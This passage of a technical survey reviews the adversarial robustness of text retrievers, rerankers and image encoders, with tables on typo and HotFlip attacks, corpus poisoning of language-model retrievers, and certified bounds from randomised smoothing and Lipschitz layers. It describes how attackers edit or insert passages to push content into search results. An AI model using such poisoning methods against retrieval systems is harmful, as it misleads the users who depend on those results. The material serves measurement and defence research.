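The same question arises for edits found by search. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, note that defences for text usually cover edits at only one level (characters, words or whole sentences) and can fail against edits at the others. They were writing about classifiers of harmful posts, but a direct comparison on search engines later gave a similar result.

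In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained three kinds of text-scoring model. Only the retriever is an encoder in the usual sense. It embeds a query and a passage separately and scores the passage by cosine similarity. The other two are rerankers, which read the query and passage together, and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers.

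Their PGD training shifts the token vectors by one gradient step within an ℓ2 budget. The training on typos, HotFlip swaps and inserted sentences uses a penalty on the score s instead. If p is a passage, p′ its altered version and q the query, the penalty is

$$w\,\max\big(0,\;s(q,p')-s(q,p)\big)^2$$

where w sets its strength. The penalty is zero if the edit lowers the score. It discourages an attacker from promoting a passage but not from burying one, so it gives a weaker kind of stability than LEAF's loss, which counts movement of the embedding in any direction. A separate penalty covers copies of the query inserted into irrelevant passages, which must not score higher than a relevant passage.

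The main attacks edited an irrelevant passage to make it rank first among 8.8 million. At each of up to 512 steps, the search tried 256 edited versions and kept the best 16. The edits were typos, HotFlip swaps or words suggested by a language model. The table gives the average number of edits needed, counting a failure as 512, followed by the success rates for inserted content.

| Training of the retriever | Typos | HotFlip swaps | Suggested words | Inserted sentence | Inserted query |
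|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.7 | 16.2 | 33.9 | 31.2% | 4.31% |
| Typos | 161 | 20.3 | 38.5 | 29.5% | 3.48% |
| HotFlip | 66.4 | 18.4 | 35.2 | 30.2% | 3.74% |
| PGD | 80.2 | 17.4 | 36.2 | 28.2% | 3.99% |
| Inserted content | 63.8 | 16.0 | 33.9 | 10.2% | 1.70% |
| All four | 163 | 24.2 | 44.0 | 10.4% | 1.28% |

PGD and HotFlip training made word swaps harder, but only by one or two edits on average. Both kinds of word swap succeeded every time against all six retrievers, and typos succeeded in at least 93.5% of attempts. HotFlip training worked much better for the reward model, where it raised the average number of HotFlip edits from 94 to 258 and cut the success rate from 95.3% to 68.3%. A defence that works well for one kind of text model may therefore do little for an encoder.

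These success rates are far higher than the 20% to 40% in the RobustEmbed experiments, but the attackers had very different tasks. The retriever's attacker could rewrite an irrelevant passage freely, while the TextAttack programs had to keep a sentence's meaning roughly intact. Still, Tamber and colleagues found that smaller attack budgets made models look more robust than they were, so the RobustEmbed results need a test with a larger search budget.

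Training on swaps gave little protection against inserted content. In the main test, Tamber and colleagues inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and counted the attack as successful if the passage's score rose at all. PGD training reduced the attack's success rate against the retriever only from 31.2% to 28.2%. For the reranker, PGD training slightly raised the success rate of inserted queries, from 3.08% to 3.29%, and typo training raised that of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training on inserted content protected much better against insertions, but it made the retriever no harder to attack with word swaps and made the reranker easier to attack that way.

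Combining all four kinds of training gave the retriever the best or nearly the best result against every attack. It also slightly improved the average quality of ordinary search results, from 57.0 to 57.7 on a standard scale. A developer who expects several kinds of attack should train against all of them, rather than rely on robustness to one carrying over to the others.

The figures for inserted content need more caution than those for edits, because the test sentences were picked at random from web pages and Wikipedia, with no search for the most harmful ones. The 10.2% is therefore an average, and a sentence chosen for its harm could do far more damage.

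## Measurements of released encoders not trained for robustness

Most encoders in use have had no adversarial training. Several research groups have attacked such encoders without retraining them and compared the results. These measurements can show how common instability is and which encoders are less stable, but they are poor evidence about causes. Two released encoders usually differ in several ways, such as training objective, data, training length and architecture, and any of these could explain a difference in robustness.

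In an early comparison of this kind, *Benchmarking robust self-supervised learning across diverse downstream tasks* (Kowalczuk et al., 2024) tested self-supervised image encoders, which learn without labels, and found that their robustness needs broad improvement. Studies from 2025 give conflicting results on whether self-supervised encoders are more robust than supervised ones.

### Eight image encoders with the same architecture

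In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared seven self-supervised encoders with one trained on labels. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output. All eight encoders are ResNet-50 networks trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images, so differences between them can't be due to the architecture or the training images.

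The researchers ran 34 attacks. Eighteen compute a separate perturbation for each image, and the other 16 compute one "universal" perturbation that the attacker adds to every image. The table gives ImageNet accuracy on clean images, the average over all 34 attacks, and the results of 40-step PGD at two ℓ∞ budgets.

| Encoder | Clean | Average over attacks | PGD, ε = 0.25 | PGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
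| MoCoV3 | 74.6% | 40.5% | 42.6% | 0.82% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 0.50% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 37.0% | 42.6% | 1.20% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 36.5% | 42.6% | 1.19% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% | 35.4% | 0.28% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% | 25.9% | 0.14% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 32.6% | 26.7% | 0.14% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 32.1% | 26.8% | 0.20% |

The supplement lists these budgets without a unit. The unit is probably one step on the 0-to-255 colour scale, because a budget of 1 on a 0-to-1 scale would let the attacker replace the whole image. If so, ε = 1 equals the 1/255 used in earlier experiments, and the smaller budget is a quarter of a step, which an ordinary image file can't store.

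Training without labels is not a reliable sign of robustness, even in this fairly well-matched group. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust than the supervised one. MoCoV3 fits that conclusion well, but DINO, SwAV and SimCLR all average below the supervised encoder.

### How averaging hides the worst case

The 40.5% average is far higher than AutoAttack results for other ordinary models because the 34 attacks vary widely in strength. At 1/255, AutoAttack left an ordinary Swin-B with 0% accuracy and the original CLIP with 0.05%. Of the 34 attacks, one that changes a single pixel leaves the supervised encoder with 73.3% accuracy, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack leaves it with 0.02%. The average is the chance that a randomly chosen image is still classified correctly after a randomly chosen attack from the list, so it overstates robustness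 against a real attacker, who would choose an attack that works.

Let a_ik equal 1 if the classifier still labels image i correctly after attack k, and 0 otherwise. With N images and K attacks,

$$\frac1N\sum_i\min_k a_{ik}\;\le\;\min_k\frac1N\sum_i a_{ik}\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_k\frac1N\sum_i a_{ik}$$

The left side is the kind of accuracy AutoAttack reports, the middle is the accuracy under the single best attack, and the right side is the average over attacks. For a fair comparison, the attacks should share a budget, as three of the attacks on MoCoV3 did at ε = 1. FGSM left 15.5% accuracy, 20-step PGD left 1.06%, and 40-step PGD left 0.82%. Their average is 5.8%, but the robust accuracy is at most 0.82%. The near-zero figures in the last column of the table therefore agree with the AutoAttack results on other models.

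The average also depends on which attacks the tester includes. Ten more attacks as weak as the single-pixel one would raise MoCoV3's average from 40.5% to about 48% without making the encoder safer. The average can even rise while worst-case accuracy falls. As SwAV's training grew from 100 to 800 epochs, its average rose from 28.4% to 32.6%, but its accuracy under 40-step PGD at ε = 1 fell from 0.30% to 0.14%. That drop is tiny, but it is no evidence that longer training made SwAV harder to attack.

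The comparison between encoders still has some value. The four encoders that beat the supervised one on average also beat it under PGD at both budgets, and at ε = 0.25 the differences are large (about 43% for the best and 26% for the worst). Some encoders seem to withstand slightly larger perturbations than others, but by 1/255, which is still invisible, all eight fail on nearly every image.

The encoders show the same spread in accuracy under universal perturbations, which apply a single pattern to the whole dataset. MoCoV3 averaged 47.8% accuracy over the 16 universal attacks, and the supervised encoder averaged 38.0%. One of these attacks, FG-UAP, left every encoder with less than 5% accuracy. The published table of perturbation budgets covers only FGSM and PGD, so the FG-UAP result is hard to compare with the results for those two attacks.

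### Fine-tuning, segmentation and detection

The ImageNet results carried over to other classification tasks when the encoder was frozen. Across nine datasets, MoCoV3 averaged 80.5% accuracy on clean images and 40.3% under attack, compared with 74.6% and 31.2% for the supervised encoder. Encoders that lost a larger share of their accuracy under attack on ImageNet also tended to lose a larger share on the other datasets, with a correlation of 0.94.

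When Çağatan and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network for each dataset, the correlation fell to 0.36 for attacks computed separately for each image, and the gap between self-supervised and supervised encoders under these attacks narrowed considerably. The correlation stayed at 0.93 for universal perturbations, so fine-tuning seems to change vulnerability to some attacks much more than to others.

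When Çağatan and colleagues compared eight encoders on CIFAR-10, the robustness ranking changed sharply after fine-tuning. Under FGSM at ε = 0.25, the supervised encoder was the most robust when frozen (42.8% accuracy) and SwAV the least (19.4%). After fine-tuning, SwAV was the most robust (79.9%) and the supervised encoder the least (62.3%). But FGSM is a poor test here. With the encoders frozen, a budget four times as large raised the accuracy of all seven self-supervised encoders, including SwAV's from 19.4% to 47.5%, which is a sign that the attack had failed. At that larger budget, 40 PGD steps reduced accuracy to at most 0.03%. Çağatan and colleagues also used FGSM to work out whether the encoder or the classifier on top contributed more to each failure, and they caution that iterated attacks might give a different answer.

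The advantage of self-supervised encoders mostly disappeared in segmentation and detection:

- In segmentation on the Pascal VOC dataset, with frozen encoders, MoCoV3's score fell from 76.2 to 19.9 and the supervised encoder's from 74.2 to 16.5. The other six ended between 18.8 and 20.5.
- In detecting people in photographs, MoCoV3 fell from 87.3 to 18.5 and the supervised encoder from 86.1 to 18.0. VICReg, one of the more robust encoders on ImageNet, fell to 14.0.
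- On COCO, a larger detection dataset, the supervised encoder did lose the most, at 67% of its clean score compared with 50% for Barlow Twins.

These scores are averages over attacks too. On Pascal VOC, every encoder scored below 0.1 under the DAG attack, while Barlow Twins scored 76.1 under Asma, a weaker attack. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation network rather than the encoder. They may be right, but in the DINOv2 experiments, an attack on the encoder alone could also ruin segmentation. Running such an attack on these eight encoders would test their embeddings more directly.

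### Searching for the cause

MoCo trains an encoder by contrasting images, using a second encoder whose weights slowly follow the first's ("momentum"). Under the 34 attacks, version 1 lost 71% of its clean accuracy, version 2 lost 52% and version 3 lost 46%. Çağatan and colleagues credit the projector added in version 2, the prediction network added in version 3, and momentum, but comparing successive versions may not isolate what makes an encoder robust.

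However, version 2 also introduced stronger image alterations, and version 3 used larger batches and dropped the stored queue of comparison images. Momentum is a particularly weak explanation because version 1 already had it and was the least robust of the three. Separating these causes would require training versions that differ in one component at a time.

Among released variants of BYOL, the one trained with batches of 128 images lost 49% of its clean accuracy under attack and the one trained with batches of 512 lost 50%, so batch size probably matters little in that range. The variant trained without colour changes lost 55%, compared with 48% for standard BYOL, but its clean accuracy was also almost 11 points lower.

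Architecture has no consistent effect either. DINO averaged 45.2% under attack with a ViT-B vision transformer and 34.2% with a ResNet-50, but the transformer is about four times as large. MoCoV3 did worse with a small transformer (28.5%) than with a ResNet-50 (40.5%).

Hesse and colleagues surveyed 326 image models and scored each by the share of its clean accuracy that it keeps under FGSM and PGD attacks. They compared matched groups of models, using different models in each comparison.

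| Comparison | Ordinary supervised | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, only the classifier trained | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Self-supervised, whole network fine-tuned | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Vision-language models such as CLIP | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Long supervised training (600 epochs) | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Adversarial training | 0.12 | 0.52 |

In the survey by Hesse and colleagues, self-supervised encoders do worse than supervised ones when frozen and better after fine-tuning, which is nearly the reverse of what Çağatan and colleagues found. The two studies used different encoders, and many of those in the survey learned from far more data than ImageNet contains. Hesse and colleagues think the extra data helps to explain the gain after fine-tuning. But more data alone didn't reliably help in their comparisons. Moving from ImageNet to a larger version raised the score of convolutional networks from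 0.14 to 0.15 and lowered that of transformers from 0.21 to 0.17.

The 0.47 for long supervised training is also suspect, because it is close to the score for adversarial training even though these models never trained on attacked images. Hesse and colleagues believe the training moves decision boundaries further from the data. Gradient masking could also explain the score, since the recipe changes the training loss as well as the length of training. Running AutoAttack on these models would help decide between the two explanations.

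### Search encoders built on language models

Measurements on text are similarly hard to interpret. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, tested eight search-engine retrievers. Contriever and BGE-M3 are older designs with 110 million and 561 million weights. The other six have 4 to 8 billion weights and are built from large language models. Of these, Qwen3, Linq and GTE are for general use, while ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed specialise in queries that require reasoning.

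In the first test, Li and colleagues changed the query in one of five ways: misspelling a word, swapping two words, replacing a word with a synonym, paraphrasing, or deleting words such as "the" and "in". They chose the changes at random, not adversarially, and repeated the draws with five seeds. They measured the percentage fall in ranking quality.

On MS MARCO, a collection of short web queries, one misspelling reduced Contriever's ranking quality by about 42% and BGE-M3's by about 17%. The three general-purpose language-model retrievers lost 6% to 12%, but DIVER and ReasonEmbed lost about 27%. Synonym substitution reduced ranking quality by 22% to 27% across all eight models. Some of that loss may be due to poorly chosen substitutions. One published example changes "when did the apple iphone se come out" to "when did the apple iphone se arriving out", which is ungrammatical.

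Query length also matters. Paraphrasing reduced retrieval performance by 13% to 20% on MS MARCO, where queries average six words, but by only about 3% on HotpotQA, where they average nearly 18. When paraphrasing changes some words, a longer query has more left to identify the topic.

The second test was a white-box attack called corpus poisoning, in which the attacker adds a few passages to a collection of millions to make them appear in the results for many different queries. Li and colleagues grouped the training queries into clusters and used HotFlip to write one 50-token passage per cluster, with an embedding close to those of the cluster's queries. They then measured how often at least one of these passages reached the top 20 results for a new query. With 50 passages, the success rates were as follows.

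| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |

Contriever's result comes from ranking passages by dot product instead of cosine similarity, which lets an attacker raise a passage's score simply by making its embedding longer. That leaves BGE-M3 as the only older encoder in a fair comparison, and DIVER and ReasonEmbed were both easier to poison than BGE-M3 on MS MARCO. The evidence that language-model retrievers resist poisoning better is therefore weaker than it appears from the first row.

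GTE's row of zeros could mean real robustness or a failed search. HotFlip relies on rough gradient estimates, so its success rate is only a lower bound on how well an attack can work, although Li and colleagues describe the white-box setting as an upper bound. The attack also had to work on many unseen queries with a few short passages. Targeting one query at a time is easier, and these attacks almost always succeeded in the 2026 tests by Tamber and colleagues, though on a different retriever. A search without gradients would be a useful check on GTE.

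Passages written for one retriever worked on another less than 1% of the time for every pair. An attacker without access to the weights would therefore need a better method, such as first training a close copy of the target.

### Size, training and the shape of the embedding space

Qwen3 comes in three sizes, so robustness can be compared across sizes within one family. On Natural Questions, the loss from misspellings fell from 17.4% with 0.6 billion weights to 10.1% with 8 billion. Poisoning success on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% to 11.0%. The trend was weaker for paraphrases and swapped words, and on Natural Questions the middle size resisted poisoning slightly better than the largest. These results suggest that size helps, but they cover only three models from one developer.

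Li and colleagues did not test the effect of training data. ReasonEmbed builds on a Qwen3 model the same size as the Qwen3 retriever, with 8 billion weights, but misspellings on MS MARCO reduced its performance at least twice as much. This hints that training can matter more than size, though ReasonEmbed's developers changed both the data and the objective, so the comparison can't separate their effects. GTE's apparent robustness remains unexplained because its training details aren't public.

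Across seven of the study's retrievers (all but Contriever), those whose passage embeddings lay closer together on average were more sensitive to small changes in wording. On MS MARCO, the correlation between average cosine similarity and the loss from synonyms was 0.97. To test whether this closeness causes the sensitivity, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 model with a penalty that spread its embeddings apart. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, average cosine similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.139 and ranking quality stayed the same, but robustness to altered queries did not consistently improve. Crowded embeddings may therefore accompany instability without causing it. The researchers also converted the same model to let each token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, as GTE does. This brought no consistent gain either, though the retraining may have been too short.

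The average spectral norm of a retriever's weight matrices predicted robustness even less well. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and for poisoning on Natural Questions the correlation was 0.01. This is consistent with the earlier point that weight norms can be a poor guide to sensitivity at actual inputs. Li and colleagues did not measure the Jacobian at those inputs, so we don't know whether it would predict robustness better.

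## Certified bounds on how far an embedding can move

Only a certificate can give an upper limit on how far an embedding moves under attack. Finding the exact limit is impractical for a large network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so researchers usually settle for looser limits.

There are two main ways to prove a bound on how far an embedding can move. Randomised smoothing averages the embedding over many noisy copies of the input and works with almost any existing encoder. The other method builds the network from layers whose sensitivity has a known maximum. For images, both methods currently give guarantees only for perturbations much smaller than those in most attack tests.

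### From noise tolerance to a guarantee

Researchers first used randomised smoothing for classifiers. A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image, classifies the noisy copy, repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability p > ½, no perturbation of ℓ2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.95) ≈ 1.645 because a standard normal variable falls below 1.645 with probability 0.95.

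Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average embeddings instead of counting votes. Let f be an encoder whose embeddings all have length one, and let n be the noise. The smoothed encoder is f̂(x) = 𝔼[f(x+n)]. The proof also needs the encoder's Gaussian robustness score at x, which rescales the average cosine similarity between noisy and clean embeddings to lie between 0 and 1:

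$$S=\tfrac12\Big(1+\mathbb E\big[\cos(f(x+n),f(x))\big]\Big)$$

The theorem states that for every x′ within ℓ2 distance ε of x,

$$\cos\big(\hat f(x'),f(x)\big)\;\ge\;2\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big)-1$$

as long as Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ.

Suppose noisy copies of an image have an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to the clean embedding, so S = 0.95, and the attacker's budget is half of σ. Subtracting 0.5 from Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645 leaves 1.145, and Φ(1.145) is 0.874. The average cosine similarity therefore can't fall below 2 × 0.874 − 1, or about 0.75, under any perturbation within that budget.

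Solving the formula for ε gives the largest budget that keeps the cosine similarity at 0.5 or above:

$$R=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\Phi^{-1}(0.75)\big)$$

With σ = 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1, this radius is about 0.24. Changing every pixel value in a 224×224 image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, which is 25 times as large. Certifying a radius of 6.1 at the same S would require noise with a standard deviation of about 6.3, six times the pixel range, and no encoder could recognise an image under that much noise.

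### Why averaging works

An encoder can tolerate random noise and still fail under attack. A noise score still supports a worst-case guarantee because the guarantee applies to the average of f over noisy copies of the input. The noisy copies of x form a cloud of points, and those of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ, so the two clouds mostly overlap if δ is short compared with σ. An attacker may find a point x + δ where f gives a very different embedding, but that one point has almost no weight in the average.

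The proof makes this precise by finding the worst possible function. The cosine similarity to f(x), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, has an average of S over the clean cloud. Among all functions with values in that range and the same average, the one whose average drops fastest when the cloud shifts by δ is a step function, equal to 1 on one side of a plane perpendicular to δ and 0 on the other. The noise along δ is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so shifting the cloud a distance ε towards the zero side lowers the step function's average from S to Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ). The encoder's average rescaled similarity therefore can't fall below this value under the same shift.

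Undoing the rescaling gives a lower bound on the dot product of f̂(x′) and f(x). Since f̂(x′) is an average of unit vectors, its length is at most one, and dividing a positive dot product by that length cannot lower it. The same bound therefore holds for the cosine similarity.

Smoothing doesn't remove the √d advantage that a worst-case perturbation has over random noise, where d is the number of colour values in the image. For a 224×224 image, √d is 388, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 97. This is 400 times the certified radius of 0.24, so the encoder has to tolerate random perturbations much longer than the worst-case ones covered by the guarantee.

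The guarantee covers only the smoothed encoder. A developer who measures S = 0.95 for CLIP and then runs CLIP without the noise has no certificate, because the output of f itself may change completely between x and x + δ.

Computing the exact average would take infinitely many noisy copies, so any real system estimates it. Xia and colleagues estimate S from 10,000 copies per image and compute the radius directly from that estimate, whereas for the classifier version of smoothing they use a lower confidence bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, the true S could be as much as 0.019 below the estimate at 99.9% confidence. Subtracting that margin would cut the radius in the example from 0.24 to 0.20.

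### Measured certificates

Ordinary encoders have modest noise scores because their training rarely includes heavy noise. Xia and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and add a small network on each side of it. A denoiser with about 10 million weights cleans the noisy image before encoding. Its training loss combines the pixel error with the cosine distance between the embeddings of the denoised and clean images. A "smoothness mapper" then moves the embedding closer to the clean one, with further loss terms that preserve the usual mean and spread of each coordinate. The theorem still applies because the denoiser, encoder and mapper together count as one encoder.

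The table gives the share of images for which the theorem guarantees a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average certified radius. SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP are image–text encoders similar to CLIP.

| Encoder | σ | Added networks | ε = 0.125 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.25 | no | 41.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.118 |
| CLIP | 0.25 | yes | 99.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% | 0.267 |
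| CLIP | 0.50 | no | 35.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.101 |
| CLIP | 0.50 | yes | 99.5% | 94.3% | 37.2% | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.50 | no | 51.8% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.134 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.50 | yes | 99.7% | 98.1% | 56.4% | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.50 | no | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.009 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.50 | yes | 90.9% | 74.0% | 22.0% | 0.363 |

More noise can shrink the radius. Doubling σ reduced plain CLIP's average radius from 0.118 to 0.101, because the larger σ didn't make up for the drop in the noise score. With the added networks, doubling σ raised the average radius from 0.267 to 0.455. These networks trained on 5,000 pictures from 50 ImageNet classes, and the 2,500 test pictures came from the same classes, so the gain might be smaller on other kinds of image.

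### From a stable embedding to a stable decision

A guaranteed cosine similarity of 0.5 may be far too low to protect a decision. Xia and colleagues work out how high it has to be. Let a_y and a_k be the clean image's cosine similarities to the best text and a competitor, and let ρ be the cosine similarity between the two texts. The competitor can't overtake as long as the perturbed embedding's cosine similarity to the clean one stays above

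$$\gamma=\sqrt{1-\frac{(a_y-a_k)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}$$

If the best text leads by 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, γ is 0.987. Certifying even the smallest perturbation then requires an average cosine similarity above 0.987 under noise, so the example's 0.90 is too low.

This explains why the certificates are much stronger for classification than for retrieval. On the 50 ImageNet classes, Xia and colleagues trained a small classification layer that separates the classes widely. With σ = 0.5, CLIP's accuracy was 95.9% on clean images and 86.7% with smoothing. Its certified accuracy was 72.6% at ε = 0.5 and 50.0% at ε = 1. Ordinary smoothing of the classifier's votes gave 73.3% and 53.0%, so certifying the representation lowered certified accuracy only slightly here.

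COCO contains many similar captions, and matching them with photographs uses no trained layer to separate them. At σ = 0.125, smoothed CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 51.9% of photographs, but the certified rate fell to 19.6% at ε = 0.125. Raising σ to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 26.8% even with no attack.

Some of the retrieval results at larger radii are hard to reconcile with the rest. At σ = 0.25, Xia and colleagues report that 9.3% of CLIP's top captions are certified at ε = 0.5. At the same noise level and radius, no ImageNet image had a guaranteed cosine similarity above 0.5, yet certifying a top caption with only a small lead over the others requires a value close to 1. The difference in datasets seems unlikely to explain the discrepancy.

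### Attacks on the smoothed encoder

Attacks provide a limit from the other side. With full access to the denoiser, mapper and encoder, Xia and colleagues minimised the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean embeddings under an ℓ2 budget. For CLIP at σ = 0.5, plain PGD and APGD, the adaptive version from AutoAttack, left the following shares of images above 0.5:

| Attack | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
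|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 79.8% | 34.2% |
| APGD | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 58.2% | 5.4% | 0.6% |

At ε = 0.5, the true share lies between the certified 37.2% and 100%. Some of this gap probably arises because the proof has to allow for a function that jumps from 1 to 0 at a plane, while a real network changes more gradually. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) derives a larger radius for classifiers with a known limit on how steeply they change. In its CIFAR-10 experiment, the larger radius brought certified accuracy closer to accuracy under PGD. However, the steepness had to be estimated by gradient search, which can miss the steepest point, so the paper presents the result as an explanation of the gap and not as a certificate.

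PGD also overstated stability at larger budgets. At ε = 8, 79.8% of embeddings stayed above the threshold under PGD, compared with 5.4% under APGD. Yet accuracy on the 50 classes stayed between 86% and 87% under APGD at every budget up to 16. This suggests that the attack is weak against the classifier, since it pushes the embedding away from its clean value without aiming for another class. An attack on the label would test the classifier better.

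Xia and colleagues also put the smoothed encoder into LLaVA and had it sort 500 pictures into ten classes, while three published attacks tried to make it choose a particular wrong class. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. For a 224×224 image, that allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to about 24, roughly 90 times CLIP's average certified radius at the same σ of 0.25. The theorem gives no guarantee for perturbations that large, so these results are purely empirical.

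| Image encoder in LLaVA | Clean | M-Attack | FOA | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 92.4% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Smoothed CLIP | 92.4% | 84.8% | 87.2% | 87.0% |
| FARE | 93.4% | 55.4% | 24.8% | 25.8% |
| Smoothed FARE | 93.4% | 75.6% | 66.2% | 68.0% |

Smoothing did far better than FARE's adversarial training in this test. Most of the gain came from averaging over noise, since smoothing without the added networks reached 66% to 70%. At 32/255, FOA reduced smoothed CLIP to 35.2% and smoothed FARE to 48.4%, so combining the two defences can help.

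Stronger attacks were probably possible. These attacks left smoothed CLIP's embeddings with an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 to the clean ones, while APGD lowered the similarity below 0.5 for almost every embedding with a perturbation of length 16. The two tests used different encoders and noise levels, but an APGD attack on the smoothed LLaVA might still lower its accuracy considerably.

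Running the defence takes much less computation than certifying it. LLaVA used eight noisy copies per image, and only the image encoder processed each one. Captioning a picture took 0.53 seconds with one copy, 0.89 with eight and 4.04 with 64. Under M-Attack, the average cosine similarity to the clean embedding was 0.450 with one copy, 0.590 with eight and 0.609 with 64, so using many more than eight gains little in practice. But an average of eight embeddings can differ noticeably from the exact average in the theorem.

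### A limit on distance, and poisoned examples

An earlier theorem needs no noise score. Pautov and colleagues proved in *Smoothed Embeddings* (2022) that averaging limits the movement of any encoder whose embeddings have length one:

$$\|\hat f(x')-\hat f(x)\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\|x'-x\|_2}{\sigma}$$

The constant is about 0.80, so in the example with ε/σ = 0.5, the smoothed embedding moves by at most 0.40. Its dot product with the clean embedding starts at 0.90 and therefore stays above 0.50. The newer theorem guarantees 0.75. For this dot product, the newer bound is never weaker, because its steepest rate of decrease is √(2/π) per unit of ε/σ.

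The older bound limits movement in every direction, but it holds even for an encoder whose embeddings become useless when noise is added to the input. If noisy copies of an input give embeddings pointing in all directions, their average is close to zero, and a small movement can turn such a short vector by a large angle.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies Pautov's theorem to a different kind of attack. In few-shot classification, a developer supplies a few labelled examples of each class, and the system compares a new image's embedding with theirs. The attacker tampers with up to T of the examples but not with the new image. For each class, the defence, LeFCert, takes the distances between the new image's embedding and those of the examples, drops the largest and smallest few, and averages the rest. It does the same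 with the distances between the examples and the class name's text embedding.

Suppose a class has five examples at distances 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, and LeFCert drops one at each end. The average of the remaining three is 0.30. An attacker who replaces the nearest example with one at distance 2, the maximum for cosine distance, raises the trimmed average only to 0.35, whereas the ordinary average would rise to 0.66. Because the worst case has a simple formula, LeFCert can certify a decision without adding noise. On Tiered-ImageNet with three poisoned examples, its certified accuracy was 92%, compared with 70% for FCert, an earlier method that ignores the text embeddings.

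Smoothing becomes useful when the attacker can change each example only slightly. If each change has ℓ2 length at most r, Pautov's theorem limits how far the example's embedding moves, so no distance can change by more than that. With seven poisoned examples on Tiered-ImageNet, a version of LeFCert that combines this limit with a denoiser certified 48% of decisions, while the earlier methods certified none. The earlier methods allow for arbitrary changes to the examples, so part of the gain comes from assuming a weaker attacker.

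### Limiting every layer

If an encoder's Lipschitz constant is at most L, a perturbation of length ε moves its embedding by at most Lε. This bound holds for every input, whereas local Jacobian penalties only encourage low sensitivity near the training inputs.

Multiplying the layers' spectral norms, as in the weight penalty of Yang and colleagues, gives an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant if its activation functions have a constant of 1, as ReLU does. This bound is often far too large because it assumes that every layer stretches the same direction as much as possible. For example, diag(2, ½) followed by diag(½, 2) leaves every input unchanged, but each matrix has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4. Fifty such pairs would also leave every input unchanged, but the bound would be 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰.

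Delattre and colleagues compared the layer product with the steepest slope they could find within 0.15 of test inputs. For ResNet-110, an ordinary image classifier, the product was 23 billion and the steepest slope was 235. For LiResNet, which is designed and trained to keep the product low, they were 37 and 22. Training ResNet-110 with noise (σ = 0.5) reduced the measured slope from 235 to 19 but left the product at about 10 billion. Noise training may therefore make a network much less sensitive near its data without giving it a useful certificate of this kind.

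Orthogonal layers keep the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants at one. An orthogonal matrix satisfies WᵀW = I, so it rotates or reflects an input without changing the input's length. Layers that never stretch their input would also keep the product at or below one, but they might shrink useful differences. If each of 50 layers shrank a difference by 10%, only about 0.5% of it would remain. Orthogonal layers preserve the size of these differences, which helps the network separate classes.

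For a classifier, Brau and colleagues give the certified ℓ2 radius as

$$\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

where F_y is the winning score and the F_j are the others. If L = 1 and the winner leads by 0.3, no perturbation shorter than 0.21 can change the label. Computing this takes one pass through the network.

### What LipNeXt certifies

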